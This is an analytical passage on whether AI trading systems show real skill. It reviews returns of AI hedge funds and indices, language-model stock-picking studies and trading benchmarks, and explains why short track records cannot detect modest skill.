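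The funds performed far worse than the experiments. Sentient Technologies, which had raised $143 million in venture capital, earned 4% in 2017 and nothing in 2018, when it liquidated its fund. The Rogers AI Global Macro fund opened in June 2018 and closed 13 months later at the same share price, so its investors earned only the dividends. AIEQ, the best-known stock-picking fund, used IBM's Watson system. By the review's figures, it lost 7.3% in 2018, when the S&P 500 lost 4.8%, and gained 31.1% in 2019, when the index gained 33.1%.

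Slightly trailing the index for two years is not evidence of skill, but two years is much too short to rule skill out. The fund closures are also hard to interpret because investors leave a new fund quickly after disappointing results, whatever the cause.

Indices of funds have longer records. An index of hedge funds that trade using artificial intelligence, published by the data company Eurekahedge, gained 115% between January 2011 and January 2020, compared with 210% for the S&P 500 and 47% for Eurekahedge's index of all hedge funds. Whether this is underperformance, as Buczynski and colleagues treat it, depends on the benchmark. Many hedge funds have little exposure to the stock market, and if these funds had none, their whole return above cash would count as alpha. The AI index also had only 13 members. Preqin, another data company, tracked 152 AI hedge funds and reported a gain of 27%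 from August 2016 to August 2019, when Eurekahedge's AI index gained 8%. Because results vary so much with the choice of funds, they can't settle whether AI hedge funds have skill.

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) provides the longest record. It counts a US hedge fund as AI-driven only if the fund's strategy description mentions using AI to predict prices or generate trading signals. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports the study's results for 7,896 funds between 2005 and 2024. The AI-driven funds beat the others by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but the difference afterward was indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage, so an influx of weaker newcomers doesn't explain the decline.

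The comparison with other funds from the same company is the strongest part of the study, because it removes differences in management and resources. The AI-driven funds beat those funds by about 0.35 points a month. The study also found that AI-driven funds' returns had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.02, compared with 0.12 for other funds in the same strategy category. By the formula for correlated stocks, 50 AI-driven funds would therefore provide as much information as about 25 independent funds, compared with about seven for 50 of the others.

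The low correlation also makes it less likely that these funds eroded each other's gains by following the same signals, though other investors could still have eroded them. The main limitation of this evidence for judging stock classifiers is that most AI-driven funds follow broad strategies across liquid markets, such as futures, and do not mainly pick individual stocks.

### Language models as traders

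Testing language models on prices from after their training data ends removes the problem of remembered outcomes, but the records are short. The most direct evidence of skill comes from a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, described by Zhu and Cai, in which GPT models classified news headlines published after their training data ended. The classifications helped to predict later price movements, especially after bad news and for smaller companies, and the effect weakened as use of such models spread. Competition would produce such a decline, which seems to have taken only a few years, but the study can't exclude other causes.

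In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several language models for stock recommendations every day, as an ordinary household might, and recorded the answers before anyone knew the outcome. The models favored large companies, high valuations and recent winners, and mostly recommended companies that got a lot of media attention. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) adds that a version of ChatGPT held about 20 assets and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia.

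The portfolios returned more than the S&P 500, but they did not earn statistically significant abnormal returns when the researchers compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance. The raw return is weak evidence of skill because the portfolios were concentrated. If Nvidia beat the index by 30 percentage points and the rest of the portfolio matched the index, a 19% holding in Nvidia would put the portfolio 5.7 points ahead. The study is preliminary, and it tested simple household questions, so it doesn't show what a professional could do with the same models.

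Several benchmarks give the models direct control of a simulated portfolio. *StockBench* (2025) supplies daily prices, company data and headlines from March to July 2025, and its designers plan to keep updating the test period so that it falls after the models' training data. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) uses live prices and news for US stocks and for Polymarket, where people bet on real events. Models that scored well there on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' preferences between their answers, did not necessarily trade better.

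*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes from live tests on stocks and cryptocurrencies that agents built on language models can trade profitably. But one of its agents lost 38.7% trading Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each version traded only one volatile stock, so a few well or badly timed decisions could explain the 60-point gap. The benchmark's best results also need correcting for the number of agent, model and asset combinations tried.

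### Which records are long enough

A record's length limits the skill it can detect. For a true Sharpe ratio to have an 80% chance of producing a t-statistic above 1.96, it must be at least 2.8/√years. For the records made after the strategy was fixed, this gives:

| Record | Length | True ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| *StockBench* | 5 months | 4.3 |
| Quantopian algorithms | 9 months | 3.2 |
| M6 competition | 12 months | 2.8 |
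| AIEQ, 2018–2019 | 2 years | 2.0 |
| Eurekahedge's AI index | 9 years | 0.9 |
| AI-driven hedge funds | 20 years | 0.6 |

The first four could reliably detect only skill that would be extraordinary for a stock classifier, whose true ratio might be 0.5. They have enough participants to compare groups, such as heavily and lightly backtested algorithms. The two fund records are long enough to judge moderate skill, but they mix stock pickers with funds that trade other assets, and funds that fail usually stop reporting.

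Zhu and Cai found few audited records of real money managed by AI, and none showing that a general type of AI system earns lasting returns, after costs, beyond what known risks explain. They note that private firms may still have such systems, since a firm with a profitable strategy has good reason not to publish it. More people are now trying AI trading with their own money. In July 2026, the broker Robinhood reported that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts in which AI agents can trade, holding more than $100 million, an average of about $1,000 each. These figures don't show whether the accounts made money.
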